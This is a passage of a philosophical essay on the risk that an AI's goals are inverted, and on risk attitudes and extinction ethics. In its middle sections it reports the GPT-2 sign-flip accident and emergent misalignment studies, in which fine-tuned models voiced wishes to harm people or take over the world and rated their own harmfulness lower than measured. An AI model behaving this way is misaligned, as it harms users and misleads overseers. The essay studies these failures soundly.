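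People who hold back usually still have a future, and they may reach utopia later by a safer route. The test then applies to the differences between the two options. Suppose waiting offers a 50% chance of utopia with a 0.01% risk of inversion, while going ahead now offers a 60% chance with a 0.21% risk. Going ahead adds 10 percentage points of success and 0.2 points of inversion, so the added risk is one-fiftieth of the added chance of success. That is acceptable if W equals B, but not if suffering counts 100 times as much.

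An inversion is also only one kind of near miss. If the machine has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, each mind might have a welfare of −1 instead of 8, so the bad outcome is only an eighth as bad as the good one is good. The test can also quantify Tomasik's comparison of utilitarian goals on Reducing Suffering. The table gives the highest ratio of error to success at which the attempt is still better than extinction, if people judge the result by the same goal they gave the machine.

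| Goal | Reversed sign | Wrong idea of happiness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict positive | no limit | no limit |
| Classical | 1 | 8 |
| Suffering weighted 100 times | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Strict negative | 0 | error doesn't arise |

A strict positive utilitarian has no limit because they ignore suffering, so neither error can count as worse than an empty universe. The second error doesn't arise for a strict negative utilitarian, who wouldn't ask for happy minds.

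### When only suffering counts

The strict negative limit for a reversed sign is zero because an empty universe already contains no suffering, so no utopia can improve on it. Tomasik therefore uses a different baseline, the future that people should expect if nobody promotes concern for suffering. He supposes that this future would contain one millionth of the maximum possible suffering.

If the maximum possible suffering is a million units, the default future contains one unit. A machine that succeeds in minimising suffering removes that unit, while one whose goal has been reversed adds the other 999,999. Giving a machine this goal therefore reduces expected suffering only if inversion is less than about a millionth as likely as success.

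The same calculation is very favourable for someone who wants more of something rare. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips compared with the number a machine could make, so a paperclip enthusiast would lose almost nothing if the machine's goal were reversed but gain a great deal if it succeeded. Tomasik thinks the same is true for someone who cares only about happiness.

He calls his calculation simplistic, and its result depends entirely on an assumed baseline. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the limit would be about one in a thousand. The calculation also doesn't imply that people should stop caring about suffering. Tomasik suspects that this concern does good, at least among people who might study these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into a machine's goals. A strict negative utilitarian could, without contradiction,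 campaign against suffering and support Yudkowsky's proposal to keep any ranking of the worst fates out of the machine.

### Whether the worst is as extreme as the best

For a classical utilitarian, the ratio of B to W depends partly on engineering. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compares hedonium, the pleasure-maximising matter of Bostrom's example, with what he calls dolorium, hardware that produces as much pain as possible per joule. If a civilisation spent a significant share of a galaxy's energy on either, the welfare of ordinary humans and animals would hardly affect the total. By symmetry, Shulman expects hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain, which would make W equal to B.

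Human experience seems to count against this, since the worst pains appear to be more intense than the best pleasures. Shulman thinks evolution explains the difference. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual encounter increases it, so pain has to be a stronger signal. Hardware designed for maximum pleasure doesn't have to guide an animal's behaviour, so its pleasure wouldn't be limited in this way. In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage, and that designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that link.

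Knutsson doubts that the comparison is clear enough to assess. He likens it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient when nobody has defined a unit of either. He also says that even if both kinds of hardware were equally efficient once built, pain hardware might be easier or take fewer resources to create. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions a more radical possibility, an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. On that view, B is zero, and no risk of inversion is acceptable if the alternative is extinction.

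Even if Shulman is right, his symmetry is between hedonium and dolorium. Most people instead want a future with friendship, knowledge and freedom, which would produce much less pleasure per joule. Suppose such a future contained a thousandth of the happiness that hedonium could provide, while an inversion filled the universe with dolorium. A classical utilitarian would then have to keep the risk of inversion below a thousandth of the chance of success. People who value friendship and knowledge for their own sake would put B higher, although their worst outcome might also include bad things besides pain.

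Another commenter on Shulman's post argued that the two extremes are likely to occur in the same futures. If powerful groups want to create vast amounts of pleasure, rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create vast amounts of pain. The threat wouldn't work on groups that didn't care about either. Shulman asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. If they were, efforts to increase s could also increase f.

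### A reversed sign at OpenAI

Programmers have already reversed a machine's goal by accident, on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe work at the AI company OpenAI on GPT-2, an early language model. They wanted it to continue passages of fiction in a happy tone. Human labellers looked at four possible continuations and chose the happiest, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these choices. They then trained GPT-2 to write text with a high score, where

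score = r − β × d.

Here r is the predicted human rating, d measures how far the new model's language has moved from the original GPT-2's, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, training for high ratings led the model to write gibberish.

While revising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the language penalty. Presumably, reversing the whole score gave −r + β × d, which rewards gibberish, and reversing the penalty again gave −r − β × d, which rewards natural language that gets the worst possible rating.

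The labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The reversed model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a training run that had gone wrong, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt production.

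Tomasik also gives an example that involves no software. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email that appeared to come from Google. The aide who checked it says he meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The attackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a nonsensical reply would have done no harm.

These cases show that competent people make sign errors, which can reverse a system's goal without making the system less capable. The OpenAI accident also fits Yudkowsky's warning about giving a machine a description of the worst outcomes, because the labellers' guidance about what to avoid led the reversed model to produce it. But the accident required two signs to flip together, the model could only write a sentence or two at a time, and anyone who had read the output would have seen the problem immediately.

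Participants in an online discussion, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about how much the GPT-2 bug proves. One put the probability of the worst outcome near zero. This participant argued that everything about a machine, including its description of human welfare and its ability to pursue a goal, would have to be nearly perfect except for a single bit, because otherwise it would use people as fuel and building material. Another asked whether the GPT-2 bug wasn't such a case. It was, but GPT-2 had a narrow task and a simple goal. A machine that could reshape the universe would need a far more complete account of human values before reversing that account led to the worst outcome instead of an ordinary disaster.

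### Emergent misalignment

A model's behaviour can also turn bad without a reversed sign. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Training on safe answers to the same requests didn't produce it.

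Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on safe code completed it by ending the friendship, while the same model trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

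Schreiber and Goldstein put 12 open models through two training runs each. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the programming task, so developers could avoid it by stopping the training early and still keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned. This makes the problem look manageable, but the link with size is a reason not to assume that it will disappear as models improve.

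The effect bears on inversion because it suggests that models learn good behaviours as one linked set and bad behaviours as another. Training that makes a model worse in one respect can therefore make it worse in many others. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this as mildly good news, because teaching a model to behave well in one respect could also improve it in others. But the page expresses strong doubt that the "goodness" inside these models is real, and little hope that the result will help with superintelligence.

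### Whether models contain something like a sign

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over misaligned answers, subtract the average for aligned answers, and treat the difference as a direction inside the model. In a seminar, Soligo (2025) reported that removing one such direction realigned models that had become misaligned through flawed code, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The directions from these models were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

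This direction seems to run from good to evil, which would make it the closest thing in a trained model to a plus or minus sign that someone could flip. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested the idea on Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They call the direction a persona because it goes with a whole pattern of behaviour. When they transplanted it into a model that shared only its earliest training with the source, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. When they removed it from a model trained on overtly harmful advice, the rate fell from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but about half of the misalignment remained after it was removed.

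They also tried to prevent the problem by steering a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% in each of three repetitions, though it should have fallen if the direction simply controlled misalignment. Steering along random directions didn't raise it. Other results depended on the training method. With flawed code, adjusting every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model produced almost no general misalignment (0.3%), while a method that uses less compute and makes more restricted changes produced 3.4%.

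So a reversible sign is a poor comparison, at least for this family of models. Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona consists of several overlapping directions rather than one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes misalignment that is broad but uneven across questions. None of these models had the exact opposite of its earlier values. The steering result is still worrying, because a reasonable attempt to keep bad values out of a model can roughly double the misbehaviour.

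### Whether the effect can be undone

An early online report, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, found that further training could return misaligned models to their original levels of alignment. Later results are less encouraging. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the right answers. They tested the models with 320 provocative prompts and scored the most harmful of ten replies to each from 0 to 1. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the wrong answers and fell only to 0.43 after the right ones. The largest model recovered best, from 0.80 to 0.18. In a parallel experiment with flawed and then safe code, the average rose to 0.39 and fell to 0.24.

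In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched a model's training between risky financial advice and safe advice, starting with the risky advice, and asked it eight harmless questions at intervals. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They also tracked the model's parameters and found no change that reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment. This doesn't contradict the evidence that certain directions influence behaviour, because Drake and Eberstadt intervened on a direction directly rather than looking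 for when it appeared. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment exists but may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggest. Most of their evidence comes from one model and one set of financial questions.

### Why misbehaving chatbots are weak evidence

None of these percentages is a sound estimate of f. A model that gives a villainous answer to one question in five gives acceptable or confused answers to the other four, whereas a cosmic inversion requires a machine that pursues the worst outcome consistently, for a very long time and against everyone who tries to stop it. The villain in these answers also probably comes from human writing. A character who threatens a friend with a gun or wants to rule the world is very different from a machine that searches for whatever people would consider most terrible.

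The researchers also deliberately chose harmful training data, measured the results on short conversations and could switch the models off. The rates varied greatly with the questions and the training method, and the apparent speed of recovery varied with the length of the answers. If these details matter so much for chatbots, we can't infer from these results how a far more capable system with a different design would behave.

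The experiments do weaken the reassuring argument that a small or narrow change to a well-behaved system can have only small or narrow effects. Developers need to test for broad changes after every round of training. This is a reason to be careful about f, but it isn't evidence that f is high.

### Small probabilities and large stakes

There is a good case that sign errors in particular are a minor problem. Programmers know about them, and a system that does the opposite of what they want will usually fail its first test. A machine that learns its goals from examples also has no single line of code that lists those goals, so a minus sign added after training couldn't simply reverse them all. Training does use a formula whose sign can be flipped, as the OpenAI accident shows, but most mistakes in that formula would produce a system that doesn't work.

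The strength of this case depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose that developers make a serious sign error in one project in 100, and that each of three tests misses one such error in 100. If the tests are independent, the chance that an error gets through is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. If all three tests share a weakness, so that they are only as good as one, the chance is one in 10,000. At OpenAI in 2019, nobody was awake to check.

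With a 50% chance of success, a classical utilitarian could accept a risk of either one in 10,000 or one in 100 million, and so could someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness. A strict negative utilitarian who used Tomasik's baseline could accept only the lower risk. Both figures overstate the danger, because an undetected sign error produces the worst outcome only if the rest of the machine works almost perfectly.

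Large stakes alone don't make tiny probabilities matter in the choice between aiming at utopia and not aiming at it, contrary to the usual reply. Making the universe a billion times larger multiplies both B and W by a billion, so their ratio stays the same. Someone who thinks W equals B can't reject a 50% chance of utopia because of a one-in-a-million risk of inversion. The reply succeeds only for people who think the worst outcome is vastly worse than the best is good, and even some of them may doubt that such small probabilities should decide anything.

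But the stakes do justify substantial precautions. On the total view, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. If W equals B and success is otherwise almost certain, a safeguard that replaced a one-in-a-million risk of inversion with an equal risk of plain extinction would justify a delay of 1,000 years. Someone who gives suffering 100 times as much weight would accept 100,000 years. People who count only those now alive couldn't justify nearly so long a delay, but they could still support error-correcting memory and a second team to check the signs.

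A wrong idea of happiness is harder to guard against, because the result may look right to the people who test it, who could share the mistake or rely on what the machine's minds report about themselves. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own harmfulness generally rose and fell with their measured harmfulness, so such reports can be informative. But in the two smaller models, the self-ratings dropped after retraining on correct trivia answers while measured harmfulness stayed higher. Across all three sizes, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after this retraining, while average measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but such a gap could make a recovery look more complete than it is.

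Suppose that an attempt at utopia has a 50% chance of success, a 20% chance of creating minds at −1 instead of 8, and a one-in-10,000 chance of inversion. For a classical utilitarian, the expected value per mind is

0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.0001 × 8 ≈ 3.8.

If suffering counts 100 times as much, it is about −16. In both cases the mistaken idea of happiness accounts for more than 99% of the expected harm.

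## Whether expected value should decide when everything is at stake

In January 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risk when the welfare of the whole world is at stake. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

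Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes, according to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He first specified that the two Earths had to be in universes that don't interact. If they were in the same universe, people from the first Earth might eventually have settled the second, so a copy might not double the value. A large future usually favours caution for the same reason, since humanity may reach it without the gamble. Bankman-Fried then accepted the hypothetical as Cowen meant it. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

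### Ten rounds of double or nothing

One round produces an expected 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, a gain of 2%. By the break-even rule, a doubling is worth any risk below 50%. A player who wins faces the same choice again with twice as much to lose and twice as much to gain, so the case for playing is as good as before. After ten rounds:

- the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%;
- if anything survives, there are 2^10 = 1,024 Earths;
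- the expected number of Earths is 0.51^10 × 1,024, or about 1.22.

Expected value has risen by 22%, while the chance of survival has fallen to about one in 840. After 100 rounds, expected value is about seven times its starting level, and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10^30.

Playing another round always raises expected value, so there is no best point to stop. Someone who always plays again is certain to lose everything eventually, even though each round looked worthwhile. A defender of expected value can reply that nobody has to play forever, but most people would already object to the result after ten rounds.

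Cowen's game is easy to refuse because many people would want much more than a second Earth in return for a 49% chance of losing the first, but it would be harder to refuse if its terms were more generous.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent deal. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

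The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with something good for certain, such as a happy civilisation of ten billion people.
2. Suppose that a large enough gain always makes up for a very slight fall in the probability of getting it.
3. Then a series of exchanges, each an improvement on the last, can reduce the probability to any level above zero.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the final long shot is better than the certainty.

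Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts this conclusion. Such a theory implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger good is better than any certain good, however great. A theory that rejects the second step is timid, because it implies that at some point a slight extra risk isn't worth taking, however much could be gained. Anyone who wants to avoid both has to give up transitivity, the principle in the fourth step. They might then prefer each ticket to the one before it and also prefer the first to the last, so whichever ticket they held, they would rather have another. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, though they accept that the problems with the other two make it more credible.

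The opening case resembles one of the devil's early offers, since it multiplies the population by a million at a risk of 1%. Refusing that risk no matter how large the resulting population would seem timid. The total view and expected value together imply accepting a risk of up to 99.9999%, which is at the other end of the series. Someone who finds the first gamble reasonable and the second absurd needs to explain where between them the exchanges stop being worthwhile.

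### The case for accepting long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept the whole series. Its main example is a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to run human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that the same donation to the second will make the research succeed and bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value favours the research, and would even if the first charity could save a billion people.

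Wilkinson shares the intuition that taking such long shots is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings give us less reason to trust the intuition, but don't show that long shots are worth taking.

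His positive arguments concern the consequences of refusing. People who refuse must turn down exchanges that look attractive, as in the devil's case. They must also either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let a tiny difference in probability make an absurdly large difference to how they rank gambles. And their choices can depend on events they can't affect, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds these results harder to believe than fanaticism, and his arguments don't depend on expected value being correct.

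Recklessness also leads to problems, and the best known comes from the St Petersburg game that Bankman-Fried mentioned. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units of value if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. By this measure, the game is better than any prize it can give. A player who had a ticket for one such game and saw the result would therefore always want to exchange the prize for a ticket to a second game, even though the two tickets were equally good at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind, whether or not it uses expected value.

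A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any guaranteed finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia. At present this obsession might not change much in practice, because the best way to pursue infinite value is probably to keep civilisation flourishing so that later people can look for it. That is a strange reason not to gamble with extinction, because the main point of preventing a catastrophe would be to protect a minute chance of infinite value, and the deaths of billions would hardly count.

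Someone who doubts a reckless theory may still end up following it. Suppose they are 99% confident in a timid theory and 1% confident in a reckless one, and average the two as if they were ordinary possibilities. If the stakes are large enough, the reckless theory will determine the average. One way to avoid this is to act only on the theory that seems most likely to be true.

### Putting a limit on value

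The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose, for example, that n years of life, or n Earths, have a value of n/(n + 1). Then one is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.67, a thousand are worth 0.999, and no number is worth more than 1.

Someone who maximises expected value on this scale accepts the devil's first three exchanges but refuses the fourth, preferring a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years to a 99.6% chance of 10,000. They also refuse Cowen's game, since 0.51 × 0.67 is only 0.34. If the smaller future in the opening case counts as one unit, they still accept a 1% risk for a future a million times larger, but the highest risk they would take is about 50% instead of 99.9999%. This seems close to what many people would say.

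But the answers change if there are people elsewhere. Suppose that 999 other planets, beyond our reach, are each as populous and happy as Earth. The total is now 1,000 Earths, and on this part of the scale each extra Earth adds almost exactly as much as the one before. Doubling Earth's population is then worth any risk of extinction below 49.95%, compared with 25% without those planets, so the same person should now accept Cowen's game. It is hard to believe that people should risk everyone on Earth because of civilisations they will never meet. Wilkinson's point about ancient Egypt is similar, since happy lives in the past also add to the total.

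Beckstead and Thomas describe other problems with putting an upper limit on value. One example compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If ten billion years is close enough to the limit, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

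A limit doesn't even rule out long shots. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't disprove a conspiracy theory that it was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. So it could be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

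Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities, but this requires a threshold. If the threshold were one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Regardless, the 1% and 99% probabilities in the opening case are far from any plausible threshold.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (*The Splintered Mind*, 2024) argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. If so, the argument for the trade can't rely on its fifth premise when the values at stake are that large. But people would still have to choose, and someone who set the theory aside could either accept or refuse the 1% risk.

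### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

A person can also value every extra happy life equally and still be cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the leading theory that allows this, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability, p, of doing at least as well as that better outcome. In the examples that follow, the weight is p raised to some power. A power of 1 gives ordinary expected value, and a higher power gives less weight to gains that might not happen.

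Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The expected number at the second reserve is 50, but with a power of 1.5 its risk-weighted value is

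0 + 0.5^1.5 × 100 ≈ 35,

so she should go to the first.

With the same power, Cowen's game is worth 0.51^1.5 × 2, or about 0.73 Earths, so she should refuse it. But the opening case is worth about 985,000, down from 990,000, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls only from 99.9999% to 99.99%. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that this kind of risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero, however small. It also hardly affects the argument for waiting. If humanity has a 95% chance of reaching a vast future without the gamble, the limit stays at about 5%, since the theory discounts both routes to that future.

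Risk aversion makes much more difference when survival could be worse than extinction. Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of a dystopia worth −100. The expected value is 40. With a power of 2, the risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.7^2 × 200 = −2,

which is slightly worse than extinction at 0.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies this theory to humanity's prospects, assuming that value is the total of human pleasure minus pain. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. In the long futures, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years.

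| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount, where the extinction would be peaceful and painless. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction therefore makes the long happy future more likely, but also the long miserable one.

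The Happy Future Fund is best by expected value, and a donation to it adds about a billion units. With a power of 1.5 or more, the order reverses, so the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund is worst. Pettigrew considers a power of 1.5 moderate risk aversion, since it would lead Sheila to accept a guarantee of about 35 species instead of a 50% chance of 100.

The weights explain the reversal. Expected value gives the long happy future 100 times as much weight as the long miserable one because it is 100 times as likely. With a power of 1.5, the happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future then counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Negative utilitarians may also prefer extinction, but because they consider suffering worse than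 happiness is good, whereas Pettigrew treats the two as equally important.

Caution can therefore favor either survival or extinction, so advice to play safe doesn't help until people decide which outcome they most need to avoid. A cautious person would try to keep humanity alive in Cowen's game, where the worst outcome is an empty world. In Pettigrew's model, the worst outcome is a billion years of misery, which extinction would prevent.

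The same weighting makes the earlier test for aiming at utopia stricter. If the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good, the attempt is better than extinction only if the risk of the worst outcome is below these limits:

| Chance of the best outcome | Limit by expected value | Limit with a power of 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 47 million |

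A risk-averse person therefore needs utopia to be twice as likely as its opposite when the chance of success is 50%, but more than 400 times as likely when success is very unlikely. Pettigrew's result depends heavily on his assumption that the long happy future is so improbable.

He changes his figures to test the result, and finds that it holds for any probability of extinction and for much larger or smaller effects from the donation. It may not hold if art, science and other achievements add value beyond pleasure. With a power of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice once these achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. The probability of the miserable future matters just as much. If it were below about one in 24 million instead of one in 10 million, the same donor should prevent extinction. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely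 enough to distinguish these two figures.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the argument applies only to donors who are themselves averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a section where a fall would badly injure them all. The hikers agree about how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

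Buchak defends a stronger principle, that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because it would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object. He proposes a weighted average that favours cautious attitudes, and only where someone might be harmed. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, he concludes that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf, and so support the Quiet End Foundation. He calls this conclusion plausible but not proven, and leaves open whether it is a reason to hasten extinction or to reject the theory of value behind it.

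One of Pettigrew's own examples raises doubt about whether this method respects people's attitudes to risk. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. Policy A gives Ann 12 or −8, depending on a coin toss, and gives Bob 0. Policy B gives Ann 1 and gives Bob 12 or −8, depending on the same toss. Both prefer A. But the total is 13 or −7 under B and 12 or −8 under A, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare before allowing for risk has to choose B. Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory of choice would choose B, since its total is higher however the coin lands. That is a good defence of choosing B, but it is hard to see how the choice defers to Ann and Bob.

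Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count, except when we act as their representatives. If most people think the leader should turn back, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to explain this by a duty not to expose others to serious risks of harm without their consent. They claim only that such a duty better explains common intuitions about this and other cases, not that it exists. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation if the patient agrees, even without knowing how cautious the patient usually is. Giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash doesn't wrong them either.

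They also argue that the method fails when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will have an equal chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child in her thirties, who is sure to have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, the method implies that she should have waited, because that child is cautious. If she has the second, it implies that she should have taken the earlier gamble, because that child loves risk.

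She could instead judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce. But then a couple might have to raise their child in an unpleasant city that would make it bold, rather than in a pleasant suburb that would make it cautious, even if the child would face the same gamble in both places. The bold child would rate the gamble more highly, although its life would be slightly worse. This is a serious problem for Pettigrew's extension, because decisions about humanity's future affect who exists on an enormous scale. It doesn't affect his first argument, about donors who are averse to risk themselves.

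### Whether extinction is the way to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond to that first argument by saying that a risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Such a person could work against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, but one makes a good future more likely and the other makes extinction more likely, the first is better whatever anyone's attitude to risk.

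The Quiet End Foundation may also be impossible. People want children, and voluntary extinction would require everyone to cooperate without a single accident. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as biological weapons or a great war, would make a miserable future more likely if anyone survived. Pettigrew leaves this risk out of his model by assuming that the end would be peaceful. He does consider charities that also improve the odds of a better future, and his result is then much more sensitive to the degree of risk aversion. With a power of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice.

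Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a strange feature in risk-weighted utility itself. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Earth and another planet will both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. With a power of 2, that gamble is worth −2 on each planet, so a risk-averse person would rather have neither civilisation. Humanity can die out now, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. It has a 50% chance of reaching it.

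If humanity dies out now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead and is worth −2. Waiting is worth −15.5, with a 35% chance that the other planet becomes a utopia, a 15% chance that it becomes a dystopia and a 50% chance that it stays empty. Under the theory, humanity should therefore die out now, even though waiting might prevent a gamble that is unacceptable under the same theory. Waiting is worth less because halving the chance of utopia cuts its weight from 49% to about 12%, while the weight of dystopia falls only from 51% to about 28%.

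The same figures apply to a gamble with humanity's future. With this attitude to risk and these odds, certain survival is worth −2, certain extinction is worth 0, and a 50% chance of extinction is worth −15.5. Someone who thought humanity's survival was slightly worse than its extinction could therefore object strongly to a project that might destroy humanity.

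## Whether people now alive may be exposed to the risk

If accepting the trade is better in expectation, consequentialists think we should accept it. Others think we can wrong someone by doing what is best overall, and Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a simple example. An unconscious man is lying on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make every passenger late. It seems wrong to let the train kill him however many passengers there are, even if their small delays add up to something worse than one death.

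The trade also puts some people in serious danger for an enormous total benefit to others. But those others would gain entire lives, not just a few minutes, so anyone who objects on similar grounds has to explain why those lives don't justify the risk.

### Who can object

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers an explanation. It holds that an act is right only if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes two restrictions on rejecting a principle. People may object only because of what it would do to them, not because it would lower total welfare. Their complaints also count one at a time, so a hundred people with headaches can't combine theirs to outweigh the complaint of one person who will otherwise die.

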